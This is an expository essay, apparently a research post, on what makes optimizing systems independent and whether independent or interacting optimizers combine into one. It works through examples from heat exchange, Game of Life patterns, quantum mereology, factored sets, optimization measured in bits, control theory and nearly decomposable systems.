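Invariant subspaces are a better guide to independence than orthogonality, but they often give parts that nobody would have picked. Suppose ten cups stand in a row and exchange heat with their neighbours. Because the exchange is the same in both directions, we can always divide the row's behaviour into ten independent components. Each is a pattern of warm and cool places along the row that fades at its own rate. The ten independent optimizers we find this way are these patterns, not the individual cups.

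If the heater's output fades at rate 1 instead of 2, the only invariant line is the x axis, so the system can't be divided into two independent parts.

Another difficulty arises when the cups don't touch, so that k is zero in the cup equations. Then x and y both decay at rate 1, but so does every linear combination of them, such as x + y or 3x − 2y, and every line through the target is invariant. The cups are clearly independent, yet the dynamics gives no reason to divide the system into the two cups rather than into their sum and difference.

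In this case a bit more realism helps. Hot objects lose heat by radiation faster than in proportion to their temperature. We can imitate this with a cubic term, so that x′ = −x − x³ and y′ = −y − y³. Each cup still follows its own rule. But the sum s = x + y now obeys

s′ = −s − (s³ + 3sd²)/4,

where d is the difference x − y. The sum depends on the difference, so the division into sum and difference no longer works and the division into cups still does. I suspect that many familiar objects owe their standing as separate parts to nonlinearity of this kind, though one example doesn't establish that.

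Physicists face the same question in quantum mechanics, where it is harder. The states of a quantum system are vectors in a Hilbert space. A system with four basic states can be treated as a pair of two-state systems, or qubits, in infinitely many ways. In *Quantum Mereology*, Carroll and Singh (2020) ask which way is right, given only the Hilbert space, the energy operator and perhaps a starting state. (Mereology is the study of parts and wholes.) The choice determines what counts as an interaction and which states are entangled, meaning that the pair can't be described by giving one state for each part.

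Tegmark tried dividing the universe into parts that are as independent as possible, hoping to recover familiar objects, but concluded that in such a division "all change grinds to a halt". He looked for the division with the smallest interaction term and proved that this minimum can always be reached using states of definite energy. In the resulting division, contact with the surroundings drives each part towards a state that never changes.

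A part in which nothing changes cannot move towards a target, so a division chosen only for independence may leave no optimizers to count. Tegmark instead looked for parts that combine independence with substantial dynamics of their own, which he called autonomy. A moving baseball can have both, even though it interacts with its surroundings far more than the minimum possible.

Carroll and Singh also look for parts that behave like classical objects, which they identify by two criteria. A part that starts in one of certain preferred states, unentangled with its surroundings, should become entangled only slowly. And if its position, or a similar quantity, has a nearly definite value, that value should not spread out quickly. They measure each kind of growth as an entropy and choose the division into parts that makes the larger of the two smallest.

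Carroll and Singh's worked example, two identical oscillators coupled through their positions, is close to the two cups. They began with the ordinary division into oscillators, altered it at random many times, and calculated the entropy for each new division. The original had the lowest entropy. But they did not consider divisions that decouple the oscillators completely, such as the one into the sum and difference of the positions, because their method assumes that the interaction is the dominant part of the energy. The example therefore shows only that the ordinary division can have lower entropy than nearby alternatives.

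Carroll and Singh doubt that their method is practical, because searching through all the divisions could take a very long time. Others doubt that there is a right division. Fields (2012), in *Consistent quantum mechanics admits no mereotopology*, argues that a quantum system can be divided consistently only if its parts don't interact, which would exclude nearly everything we call an object. *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"* (2026), a response to a paper by Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio, sets out basic obstacles to a unique division emerging. *Subsystems (in)dependence in GIE proposals* (2025) states that a suitable division is not even guaranteed to exist in systems with infinitely many dimensions.

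### Actions whose order makes no difference

Another approach divides a system according to what someone can do to it. *Agents, subsystems, and the conservation of information* (Chiribella, 2018) defines an agent as a set of actions, each of which turns one state of the system into another. Two agents act independently if their actions commute, meaning that doing any action of one agent and then any action of the other has the same result as doing them in the reverse order.

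If one agent can add 1 to a number and another can double it, they do not act independently, because the order of their actions affects the result. Starting from 3, adding first gives 8 and doubling first gives 7. But suppose one agent can change only the x coordinate of a particle in a plane, and another can change only its y coordinate. Their actions commute, and Chiribella treats the particle as two subsystems, one for each axis. These subsystems are in the same place, so their independence does not depend on distance.

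Chiribella finds an agent's subsystem by imagining an adversary who can perform every action that commutes with all of the agent's actions. The subsystem is whatever the adversary cannot alter. The division therefore depends on what agents can do, which avoids the question of which division is right in itself. Someone who can heat each cup separately divides the system into cups, while someone who can change only the sum or the difference of the temperatures divides it into the sum and the difference.

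However, two agents' actions can commute even when the agents are not separate. If two people can turn the same dial by any angle, the order of their turns makes no difference, but they both control the same dial. The same thing happens in one of Chiribella's quantum examples, where an agent's strongest adversary has exactly the same actions as the agent. He therefore calls two agents non-overlapping only if doing nothing is the one action they share.

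That condition alone is still too weak. Suppose one person can turn the dial only by multiples of 90 degrees, and the other only by multiples of 120. The only turn they share is zero, so they don't overlap, even though they turn the same dial. The main results avoid this case by considering only pairs in which each agent has every available action that commutes with all of the other's actions. If turning the dial is the only possible action, each person could then turn it by any angle, and they would overlap.

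Applying this to optimizers also requires care about what counts as an action. Heating one cup by five degrees commutes with heating the other by five degrees, even if the cups are touching. To detect the contact, we have to count the cups' own temperature changes as actions. Suppose two touching cups start at 60 and 0 degrees and take turns moving halfway to the other's temperature. If the first cup goes first, they reach 30 and 15. If the second goes first, they reach 45 and 30. If the cups are instead apart in a room at 0 degrees, and each moves halfway to room temperature, they reach 30 and 0 in either order.

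### Disjoint histories

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, calls two variables "orthogonal" if nothing that helps to determine one also helps to determine the other. This sense of the word does not involve angles.

The definition starts with a finite set of possible states. A variable sorts the states into groups, one for each of its values. A factorization is a set of variables, called factors, such that every combination of their values picks out exactly one state. Each factor must have at least two values. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values determine the variable's value. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.

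One way to factor the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11 is into the first digit and the second digit. Each digit's history contains only itself, so the two digits are orthogonal. Whether the digits are equal is a third variable, and we need both digits to work it out. Its history contains both factors, so it is not orthogonal to either digit.

But we could also use the first digit and whether the digits are equal as the factors, because together they also determine the state. The first digit is then orthogonal to equality, and the second digit has both factors in its history. A similar factorization uses the second digit and equality, and a trivial one uses a single four-valued factor, which makes four in all. So the factorization isn't unique even with four states, though here we can list all the options.

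Garrabrant hopes to use data to choose between the factorizations. In any probability distribution on a factored set, the factors are statistically independent. His main theorem implies that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in all such distributions. Suppose the digits come from two separate coins, and the second coin gives 1 nine times out of ten. The digits are then equal 90 per cent of the time when the first digit is 1, but 10 per cent of the time when it is 0. Equality and the first digit are therefore dependent, which counts against using them as the factors.

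This no longer works with two fair coins. All four states are equally likely and any two of the three variables are independent, so the data give no reason to prefer any of the three pairs. Garrabrant acknowledges that his framework has no reasonable way to handle this distribution. The problem resembles the one with the separate cups, where every division looked the same because the cups cooled at equal rates.

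The philosopher Nelson Goodman made up odd concepts of the same kind. In Garrabrant's version, a symbol's number (0 or 1) and colour (blue or green) are chosen independently. The symbol is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. We could describe every symbol by its number and whether it is bleen, but colour seems more natural than bleenness. Histories offer a way to explain this, since colour is a factor and bleenness has to be worked out from colour and number.

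The definition applies to the Game of Life if the factors are the starting states of the cells in a large finite region. The history of a cell's state after n steps lies inside the cell's past light cone. If two cells are more than 2n apart, their light cones share no starting cells, so their histories are disjoint and their states after n steps are orthogonal. Causal separation is thus a special case of disjoint histories.

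This result requires every combination of starting cells to be possible. Suppose the set of contexts contains just four boards: one with only an eastbound glider, one with only a westbound glider, one with both and one with neither. The presence of one glider is then orthogonal to the presence of the other. Now remove the board with only the westbound glider. Because 3 is prime, the remaining set of three boards has only the factorization with a single factor, so the two variables share their whole history. Neither glider has any more influence on the other than before. The only change is that a westbound glider now guarantees an eastbound one.

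For the planets, the factors would be the 6N starting coordinates. Each can take infinitely many values, so the set of states is infinite. Garrabrant expects his main theorem to still hold for infinite sets with finitely many factors, but he has not proved it. With infinitely many factors, it is not even clear how to define orthogonality.

Histories also include starting coordinates that have only small effects, because a coordinate belongs to a variable's history if it makes a difference in even one state. Under Newtonian gravity, there are starting states in which the planets only just touch or only just miss, and moving the Earth would change whether they collide. The Earth's coordinates therefore belong to the history of the collision, although they make no difference to it in almost every other state.

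## Is the combination of two independent optimizers an optimizer?

The commenter who suggested a notion of independence assumed that the union of two independent optimizing systems is "of course" an optimizing system too. This is true if both systems stay in their target sets once they arrive, but it can be false if they only pass through.

### Targets that last

Let A and B be dynamically independent, so that one step takes the pair of states (a, b) to (f(a), g(b)), where f is A's rule and g is B's. Let A have basin X and target set T, and let B have basin Y and target set U. Suppose both systems fix their targets. Then from any a in X, A eventually reaches T and stays there, and from any b in Y, B eventually reaches U and stays there. Once the slower system has reached its target, both systems are in their targets at every later step.

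The joint system therefore reaches and stays in T × U, the set of all pairs with a first member in T and a second in U, from every starting pair in X × Y. No other starting pair works, because if the joint system stays in T × U, then A stays in T and B stays in U, so each must have started in its own basin. The joint target is the product of the two targets, and the joint basin is the product of the two basins. If A goes from 8 states to 1 and B from 6 to 2, the joint system goes from 48 states to 2.

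Flint's definition also requires the system to keep heading for its target when something disturbs it. Vanessa Kosoy's review of *The ground of optimization* pointed out that this clause is redundant, because a system that stays in its basin will still reach the target. The joint system therefore recovers from any disturbance that leaves the parts independent and each in its own basin, even one that hits both parts at once. The proof doesn't cover a disturbance that makes the parts dependent, such as moving one eater right next to another.

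The proof assumes that each target concerns only the system it belongs to. The eater's minimal property violates this assumption because it requires the rest of the board to be empty. Suppose two distant eaters each destroy a glider. The final board contains two eaters, so it satisfies neither eater's property, and no board satisfies both. To combine the eaters, we have to restate each target as a condition on one region ("this region contains the eater and nothing else") that doesn't constrain the rest of the board.

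Real systems don't stay in their targets forever, which is why Flint suggested considering them only up to some time T. Because of this, the combination of two optimizing systems may not be one itself. It can reach its joint target only if the slower system reaches its own target before the faster one leaves. For example, a soap bubble returns to a sphere when a draught deforms it, but it bursts within minutes, while a tree seedling next to it takes decades to reach full size. Each is an optimizing system for a while, but the bubble is gone long before the tree is fully grown.

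Flint also speaks only of a "tendency" to reach the target. If 100 independent systems each have a 99 per cent chance of reaching their targets, the chance that all of them do is only 37 per cent. Whether the collection tends towards its joint target then depends on how high a probability counts as a tendency.

### Targets reached in passing

A blinker alternates between horizontal and vertical at every step, so whichever way it starts, it is horizontal within one step. It achieves the property "horizontal" but does not fix it, because it turns vertical again on the next step.

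If two blinkers are placed on a board so that their live cells are always more than two cells apart, they stay independent forever by the distance theorem, as two still lifes do. If one starts horizontal and the other vertical, each reaches its target of being horizontal, but they are never horizontal at the same time, so the pair never reaches the joint target.

Of the four possible starting pairs, only the two in which the blinkers are in phase reach the joint target. The joint basin is therefore half of the product of the individual basins.

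The outcome can be different with other periods. A pulsar is an oscillator that repeats every three steps. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, a blinker and a pulsar go through every combination of their phases in six steps, so they reach any joint target of this kind. If the two periods have a common factor, whether the systems reach the target depends on their starting phases.

Krakovna and Kumar mention that any property can be made permanent by adding to it every state that its members later turn into. For the blinker, this adds "vertical" to "horizontal". The union then works, but the target now contains both of the blinker's states and, much as with the bottle cap, is no smaller than its basin.

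The commenter's examples don't have this problem, because a collision between planets is permanent and a lone cell that dies on an empty board does not come back.

### Infinitely many systems

The proof for two systems works for any finite number of them, because a finite list of finishing times has a latest one, but an infinite list may not. For example, suppose there is an infinite row of eaters, each with a glider approaching in its own lane, far from all the others. The first eater has destroyed its glider and repaired itself by step 100, the second by step 200, and so on. Every eater eventually finishes, but at every step infinitely many gliders are still on their way, so the board never reaches the state in which all the eaters are alone.

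Any finite collection of these eaters reaches its joint target. An infinite collection also does if all its members reach their own targets within some fixed number of steps. For example, infinitely many lone cells, scattered far enough apart, all die in the first step.

### Measuring optimization in bits

So far, an optimizing system has only needed a target smaller than its basin. Measuring how much smaller the target is might let us exclude dull combinations. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews ways to quantify optimization, starting with a measure that Yudkowsky proposed. This measure is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Achieving the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

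An optimizing system in Flint's sense has no ranking of outcomes, but we can adapt the measure by treating all the target states as good and the rest of the basin as bad. If |X| is the number of states in the basin and |T| the number in the target, the score is

log₂(|X| / |T|).

For two independent systems that fix their targets, the products in the proof turn into sums:

log₂(|X||Y| / |T||U|) = log₂(|X| / |T|) + log₂(|Y| / |U|).

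A system that goes from 1,024 states to 1 scores 10 bits, and one that goes from 64 states to 4 scores 4 bits. Together they score 14 bits. Claude Shannon's measure of information, which the review uses as its model, is also additive for independent messages.

The two blinkers' scores don't add up to the pair's score. Each blinker goes from two states to one and scores 1 bit, but the pair also goes from two starting states to one, so it scores 1 bit instead of 2.

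Additivity also depends on how the targets combine. Suppose two independent systems each achieve the second-best of eight outcomes. If a joint outcome counts only when it is at least as good on both sides, 4 of the 64 joint outcomes qualify, which gives 4 bits. If we instead rank joint outcomes by the sum of the two ranks, so that a better result on one side can make up for a worse one on the other, 6 outcomes qualify and the score falls to about 3.4 bits.

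### The choice of baseline

Yudkowsky's measure can also use a probability distribution over what would happen by default, instead of a plain count. In an example from the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a robot that tidies a room scores 11 bits if the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it.

Suppose two such robots work in two rooms in different buildings. If the rooms' chances of being tidy without the robots are independent, the robots score 22 bits together. But if the only alternative to the robots is a cleaner who would have tidied both rooms with a probability of 1 in 2,048, then the default probability that both are tidy is also 1 in 2,048, and the joint score is 11 bits. The robots have no effect on each other in either case. The scores don't add up in the second case because, without the robots, whether one room is tidy is correlated with whether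 the other is.

One comment gives a formula for this gap. It divides the default probability of doing at least this well on both sides by the product of the two separate probabilities, then averages the logarithm of the ratio. The result is a kind of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two sides are independent by default. In the example with the cleaner, the logarithm for two tidy rooms is 11 bits, the amount missing from the sum.

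Some commenters objected to having a baseline at all. One argued that someone who understood the robot completely would expect a tidy room, and so would have to say that no optimization had taken place. The reply was that the baseline describes the room without the robot, so knowing more about the robot doesn't change it. Another commenter thought that choosing the right default distribution was most of the problem. The score based on basins also depends on this choice, because counting the states in a basin treats them all as equally likely.

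### Idle parts

Suppose the system that goes from 1,024 states to 1 is paired with an idle system that has 2²⁰ states (about a million) and never changes state. The idle system's target is its whole basin, so it scores zero. The joint system goes from 2³⁰ states to 2²⁰ and scores 10 bits, the same as the active part alone. The tree with the rock beside it is such a pair, so it meets any threshold that the tree meets alone.

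We could instead require the target to be small in absolute terms. This would exclude the pair, because the joint target has about a million members, while the active part's target has one. But it would also exclude trees, because a full-grown tree can have an enormous number of shapes.

Another possibility is to divide the score by the size of the basin in bits. The active part then scores 10 out of 10 and the pair 10 out of 30. This penalizes idle parts, but it also rewards cutting a system into fragments. If the active part consists of ten switches that each turn themselves off, a single switch scores 1 out of 1, the same ratio as all ten together. The active part joined to the system that goes from 64 states to 4 scores 14 out of 16, which is lower than the active part's ratio alone, even though neither system is idle.

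Parts that reset themselves cause the opposite problem. A commenter on Flint's essay noted that one can add any number of dummy variables to a system and have the dynamics set them to zero at each step. Each two-valued dummy variable then adds one bit to the size of the basin, while the target stays the same size.

The empty part of a Game of Life board behaves much like this. Suppose there are 1,000 sites, far enough apart not to interact, and each may or may not start with a lone live cell. All 2¹⁰⁰⁰ starting arrangements lead to the same empty region after one step, so this region scores 1,000 bits. Suppose there is also an eater well away from these sites, with either no glider or one glider at any of 1,023 distances. All 1,024 possibilities end with the eater alone in its region, which adds 10 bits. The whole board scores 1,010 bits, nearly all of them from the empty region.

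This is the withdrawn example of the empty board again, with numbers. A block in the eater's place, with no gliders, would leave the board with 1,000 bits, and the total alone doesn't show that the block contributes none of them. Additivity lets us assign the block zero bits, but only after we have used independence to decide where to divide the board.

### How much smaller is smaller?

Another commenter asked whether a system would still count as an optimizer if its target had one state fewer than the whole state space. With 1,024 states, such a system would score about 0.0014 bits. For finite state spaces, the score therefore measures how much a system optimizes rather than whether it does.

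In continuous spaces we compare volumes instead of counting states, and a target that is a single point has no volume, so its score is infinite. Allowing a tolerance around the target fixes this, but the size of the tolerance is arbitrary. Ignoring velocity, if a ball can start anywhere in a valley 100 metres wide, getting within a strip one metre wide at the bottom scores 6.6 bits, and getting within a strip one millimetre wide scores 16.6 bits.

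A more serious difficulty is that the score can depend on how much detail the description includes. A commenter on Flint's essay objected that no closed physical system moves into a smaller set of states, because entropy increases. In classical mechanics, this follows from Liouville's theorem, by which the motion of a closed system preserves volume in phase space. If every state in a basin of finite volume ends up in the target and stays there, the target must have at least as much volume as the basin, so the score cannot be positive. The ball in the valley seems to be an exception only because its description leaves out the heat from friction. If we include that heat, the combined system of the ball and the air and soil it warms cannot have a positive score.

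The score therefore depends on how the system is described, which matters for an objection that a commenter on Flint's essay credited to Ramana Kumar. If we put a big black hole in the middle of a galaxy, does the galaxy become a system that optimizes for having one there? By Flint's definition it seems to, at least for the matter that the black hole captures, since a star in a stable orbit can keep orbiting. From outside, a settled black hole is described by only its mass, charge and spin, so a vast number of starting states lead to very few end states. But by the standard theory of black-hole entropy, a black hole has more microscopic states than the matter that formed it, so the target is larger than the basin when we count those states.

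Independence doesn't help here, because the black hole acts on everything it captures, and we can't set it aside as we did the rock. Krakovna and Kumar suggested comparing the empty board to a black hole when they defended the board as an example.

Whether the universe as a whole is a counterexample to the union claim depends on which basin and target we choose. It contains many optimizing systems, but *The ground of optimization* denies that it is one itself, or allows at most that it is an extremely weak one. Flint takes all possible arrangements of matter as the basin and the most disordered ones, which make up nearly all of the basin, as the target. If we instead take the states in which a particular tree is viable as the basin, and the states in which it has grown as the target, the universe counts as an optimizing system for as long as the tree lives.

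### End states that belong to the pair

We can sometimes tell from the shape of the set of end states, but not from its size, whether two optimizers form more than a collection. Suppose A and B are independent and can start in any combination of states from X and Y. After n steps, every state that A can be in occurs together with every state that B can be in, so the set of joint states is a product. If it isn't a product, A and B must have interacted.

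In a system of two lamps, the first never changes and the second copies the first at every step. The four starting states lead to two end states, "both on" and "both off". If the set of end states were a product of one set for each lamp, it would also contain "first on, second off", which is not an end state. The lamps therefore interact, although the second never affects the first.

We can also measure this. Let E be the set of joint end states, and let E₁ and E₂ be the sets of states in which the first and second system can end up. Then

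log₂(|X||Y| / |E|) = log₂(|X| / |E₁|) + log₂(|Y| / |E₂|) + log₂(|E₁||E₂| / |E|).

The last term is zero if E is a product and positive otherwise. For the lamps, the equation is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. Either lamp can end up on or off, so each scores zero alone, and the one bit comes entirely from the relation between them. For the active system with its idle companion, the equation is 10 = 10 + 0 + 0. The last term therefore distinguishes a target that only the pair has from one that a single part has by itself, which the total score could not do.

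Two precautions are necessary. The systems must be able to start in any combination, since a shared past can otherwise rule out some combinations of end states. The end states must also all come from the same step. For example, if two independent blinkers both start horizontal, they are always both horizontal or both vertical. Someone who collected all the states the pair visits would get a set that isn't a product and wrongly infer an interaction, even though the pair has only one possible state at each step.

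A product target does not prove independence. If two lamps swap states at every step, each lamp's next state depends entirely on the other's current state, yet all four combinations occur. Any target with a single member is also a product, so the test can't detect an interaction between two touching cups of tea that both end up at room temperature.

Checking the cups earlier can reveal that they are dependent. If each starts between 0 and 60 degrees above room temperature, with k = 10 as before, then after 0.1 units of time both can be at 0 degrees or both at about 54. If the set of possible joint states were a product, it would also include one cup at 54 and the other at 0, but the cups can differ by at most about 7 degrees at that time. The swapping lamps pass this test at every step, so detecting their dependence requires changing one lamp and watching the other.

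### Does the combination deserve the name?

Krakovna and Kumar withdrew the empty board as an example but didn't change the definition of robustness, so every finite pattern still satisfies it. They and the commenter agree that such combinations are dull. They disagree about whether a good definition should exclude these combinations or a second step should split them into their parts, as the commenter proposed.

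I find the second option more convincing because the proof for lasting targets uses nothing specific to the Game of Life. Any definition based on basins and targets will count such unions as optimizers unless it adds a condition about the parts.

Flint seems to reject both, since he responded to Filan's question about the liver by refusing to ask which part of a system does the optimizing. *The ground of optimization* compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is its true engine of locomotion. Filan later explained in the comments that he did consider the liver an optimizer, because it reliably performs various tasks and keeps the body in balance. His point was that it doesn't optimize its owner's income.

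But a liver and the rest of the body interact constantly, so the commenter's method would not split them. It splits the tree from the rock because removing one leaves the other's behaviour unchanged. Flint's refusal concerns parts that depend on each other, so one can accept it and still divide a system wherever its parts are independent.

Flint's own comparison has an answer of this kind. If nothing else acts on a planet and a star, their motion splits exactly into the motion of their common centre of mass and the motion of one body relative to the other, and these two parts are independent. The orbiting is entirely part of the relative motion, so it belongs to neither body.

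## What happens when two optimizers interact?

The commenter who proposed splitting the Game of Life board into independent optimizers also asked about the opposite case. Suppose optimizer A achieves property X alone, and optimizer B achieves property Y alone. If we put them in contact, does the pair tend to achieve certain sorts of properties?

Even small systems of equations show several different outcomes. These are very simple optimizers, but under most definitions of optimization, anything with an attractor counts. *Defining optimization* accepts this but treats such cases as boring.

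### Two controllers in one room

Suppose a heating and cooling unit set to 22 degrees changes the temperature T of a room at the rate −a(T − 22), where a is the unit's strength. Alone, it brings the room to 22 degrees from any starting temperature. A second unit, of strength b, is set to 18. With both running,

T′ = −a(T − 22) − b(T − 18).

The temperature stops changing when the two terms cancel, which happens at (22a + 18b)/(a + b). The room settles at 20 degrees if the units are equally strong, and at 21 if the first is three times as strong as the second. Neither unit has 20 or 21 as its target, but the room returns there after any disturbance, at rate a + b, which is faster than with either unit alone.

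Someone who saw only the thermometer would conclude that the room contained one optimizer, set to 20. But the electricity meter would show that the room continued to use power, because at 20 degrees the first unit is still heating and the second is cooling at the same rate.

The compromise depends on how the units work. Suppose each unit instead keeps raising or lowering its output for as long as the room is off its setting, which engineers call integral control. Let u and v be the outputs, T₀ the outdoor temperature and c the rate of heat loss:

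T′ = u + v − c(T − T₀)
u′ = 22 − T
v′ = 18 − T.

Either unit alone brings the room exactly to its own setting. Together they again hold it at 20 degrees, but u now rises by 2 per unit of time while v falls by 2, indefinitely. Real units have a maximum power, so if the first reaches its maximum while the second still has enough power in reserve, the second brings the room down to 18 degrees.

Whether two optimizers conflict also depends on their targets. A heater that only keeps a room at or above 18 degrees doesn't conflict with a cooler that only keeps it at or below 22, because any temperature in that range satisfies both. If the heater were set to 22 and the cooler to 18, no temperature would satisfy both.

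### Keeping both targets or losing both

In the next example, each optimizer has its own variable:

x′ = −x + ay
y′ = −y + bx.

If a and b are zero, x and y each return to 0 at rate 1. If both are 0.5, adding and subtracting the equations shows that the sum x + y decays at rate 0.5 and the difference x − y at rate 1.5. Both variables still return to their targets of 0, but more slowly. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, x is about 0.12 after three units of time, compared with 0.05 if it were alone.

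If a and b are both 2, the difference between x and y decays at rate 3, but their sum grows at rate 1. From the same starting point, x and y are both about 10 after three units of time and still growing. The only states that return to the target are those where x and y start exactly opposite, so the interaction has shrunk the basin of attraction from the whole plane to a single line.

Real quantities do not grow forever, so we can add a limit by replacing 2y with 2 tanh y and 2x with 2 tanh x. Tanh is close to its argument near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. The pair now has two new resting places, where x and y are both about 1.9 or both about −1.9. It goes to the first if x + y starts positive and to the second if x + y starts negative. Neither variable has such a resting place alone. The set of end states isn't a product either, because a positive x never occurs with a negative y.

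### The small-gain theorem

For any a and b, the pair returns to 0 exactly when ab is less than 1. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, gives a more general condition of this kind in control theory, the study of how to steer systems by feedback.

The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can magnify an input signal. In the example, y is the input to the first system. If y stays constant, x settles at ay, and if y varies, x responds less strongly. The first system's gain is therefore |a|, and the second's is |b|. According to the theorem, if two systems are stable alone and the product of their gains is less than 1, they are also stable when each takes the other's output as its input.

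A disturbance shrinks each time it goes around the loop if the product ab is less than 1. With a = b = 0.5, the product is 0.25, so a disturbance of size 1 comes back with size at most 0.25, then at most 0.0625, and so on. Including the original disturbance, these sizes add up to at most 4/3. With a = b = 2, the product is 4, and this argument gives no limit on the total.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a = 2 and b = −2, so that a positive y pushes x up while a positive x pushes y down. The product of the gains is again 4. But if we calculate how the squared distance from the target changes, the cross terms cancel:

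(x² + y²)′ = 2x(−x + 2y) + 2y(−y − 2x) = −2(x² + y²).

The state spirals towards 0, and its distance from 0 shrinks exactly as fast as it would if the two optimizers didn't interact. The theorem doesn't cover this case because gains measure only the size of an influence, not its direction.

The theorem's requirement of a finite gain also matters. The system x′ = −x + xy returns to 0 when y is 0. If something holds y at 2, however, the equation becomes x′ = x, and x grows without limit from any starting value except 0. So a system can be perfectly reliable alone and still fail under a modest, steady input. To exclude such systems, control theorists use a stronger requirement called input-to-state stability. The system must reach its target when there is no input, and stay within bounds that depend on the input's size when there is one.

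### Steady states of coupled systems

The commenter's question specifies what A and B do alone. A theorem about steady states shows exactly what else we need to know. Spivak (2015), in *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic*, considers systems that receive an input, change state, and produce an output that depends on the state. A state is steady for a given input if that input leaves it unchanged. Each system has a matrix with a row for every input and a column for every output, and each entry is the number of steady states with that input and output.

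We can calculate the matrix of a connected system from the matrices of its parts. For systems in a chain, we multiply the matrices. For systems side by side, we take the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For feedback, we take the partial trace, which adds up certain diagonal entries. In Spivak's largest example, eight connected systems have 5,832 joint states. Matrix arithmetic gives the steady states without listing the rest. There are sixteen under one of the two possible inputs and two under the other.

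For a smaller example, put two lamps with light sensors opposite each other. Each lamp's output is its own state, and its input is the other lamp's state. A lamp is alone if its input is always "off". Consider three kinds of lamp, with "off" as the first row and column:

| Kind of lamp | Rule | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | always turns off | (1 0 / 1 0) |
| Copying | takes the state of the other lamp | (1 0 / 0 1) |
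| Inverting | takes the opposite state | (0 1 / 1 0) |

For two lamps in a loop, the number of steady states is the sum of the diagonal entries of the product of their matrices. Two lamps that ignore each other have one steady state, with both off, while two that copy each other have two, with both off or both on. Yet both kinds of lamp turn off when alone. A lamp's behavior alone depends only on the first row of its matrix, but what happens when two lamps are connected also depends on the second row.

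If one lamp copies the other's state and the other lamp does the opposite of the first, the pair has no steady state. Alone, the copying lamp would turn off and the inverting lamp would turn on. Together they cycle through all four combinations of on and off, repeating every four steps. Each lamp repeatedly reaches the state it would settle in alone, but doesn't stay there.

The matrices do not include basins, though. For example, two copying lamps that start in different states swap them forever and reach neither of their steady states. The matrices also do not show whether a steady state is stable. Spivak proves that for continuous systems we can determine stability from the parts too, to a linear approximation, but only if we know how each part's rate of change depends on its state and input, and how its output depends on its state.

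Watching a part alone tells us only the first of these, which can mislead in both directions. In the equations for x and y with a = b = 2, two stable parts made an unstable pair. The opposite happens in Spivak's system x′ = 2x − 3b + a, with inputs a and b. It runs away from its steady state if the inputs are constant, but feeding x back in as b gives x′ = −x + a, which is stable.

### Weak links between groups

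The interaction between two optimizers may be too weak to matter for a while. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) studied systems whose variables fall into groups, with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. They called such systems nearly decomposable. A system with no links between groups is completely decomposable and consists of independent subsystems.

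Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, gives a precise version for systems of the form x(t + 1) = x(t)Q. Here x is a row of shares that add up to one, and every row of the matrix Q also adds up to one. The matrix is nearly completely decomposable if

Q = Q* + εC,

where Q* has no links between groups, C contains the links, and ε is a small number.

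Suppose four identical cups of tea stand in a perfectly insulated box. Cups 1 and 2 touch, and so do cups 3 and 4. Every minute, 30 per cent of the heat in each of the first two cups moves to its partner, and 20 per cent in each of the other two. A thin wire between cups 2 and 3 carries 1 per cent each way:

```
0.70  0.30  0     0
0.30  0.69  0.01  0
0     0.01  0.79  0.20
0     0     0.20  0.80
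```

Since the cups are identical, we can use temperatures instead of shares of heat. If the cups start at 80, 40, 20 and 0 degrees above the surrounding temperature, repeatedly multiplying by this matrix gives the following.

| Minutes | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| 60 | 49.2 | 48.8 | 21.3 | 20.6 |
| 500 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 | 34.8 |

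Without the wire, the first pair would be at 60 degrees after ten minutes and the second at about 10. The actual temperatures are within three degrees of that, so for the first ten minutes we can treat the pairs as two independent optimizers, each evening out its own temperatures. Over the following hours, the temperatures of the two pairs converge to 35 degrees, the average of all four cups.

Courtois divides this process into four stages. In the short-run dynamics, each group moves towards its own equilibrium, and in the short-run equilibrium, each group has reached it. In the long-run dynamics, the groups slowly change together, and in the long-run equilibrium, the whole system has settled. The length of the first stage hardly depends on ε, but a smaller ε delays the third. In the example, the gap between the pairs halves about every 70 minutes. If the wire carried a tenth as much heat,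 halving the gap would take nearly 12 hours, but cups 1 and 2 would even out as quickly as before.

Ando and Simon proved two theorems about such systems. The first is that, for any accuracy we want, there is a nonzero link strength below which we can ignore the links in the short run. The second is more surprising because it covers the long run, when the links have had time to take effect. Even then, the variables within a group stay in approximately the same ratio as they would without the links. After an hour, the first pair has cooled by more than ten degrees on average, but its two cups are still within half a degree of each other.

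So weak contact preserves only some targets. If the first pair's target is for its cups to be equally warm, the pair stays at that target throughout. If the target is for both cups to be at 60 degrees, the pair gets close and then moves away from it.

It also allows a simpler description of the long run, with one variable for each group. Once the cups in a pair are about equally warm, half of the pair's heat is in the cup attached to the wire, so 0.5 per cent of the pair's heat crosses the wire each minute. A two-by-two matrix with this figure predicts that the pairs will average 48.7 and 21.3 degrees after an hour, and the actual averages are 49.0 and 21.0. The groups can form larger groups with still weaker links between them, and the same method works at each level.

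The theorems have conditions besides a small ε. The proof assumes that the matrix's roots, or eigenvalues, are distinct. Each eigenvalue is the number by which one independent pattern of change is multiplied at each step. Without the wire, the temperature difference in the first pair is multiplied by 0.4 each minute and the difference in the second by 0.6. If both pairs exchanged 30 per cent, both numbers would be 0.4. Even the thinnest wire would then mix the two fast patterns so that each involved all four cups, and the proof would no longer apply. The temperatures would still behave in much the same way, so the condition is stricter than this example needs.

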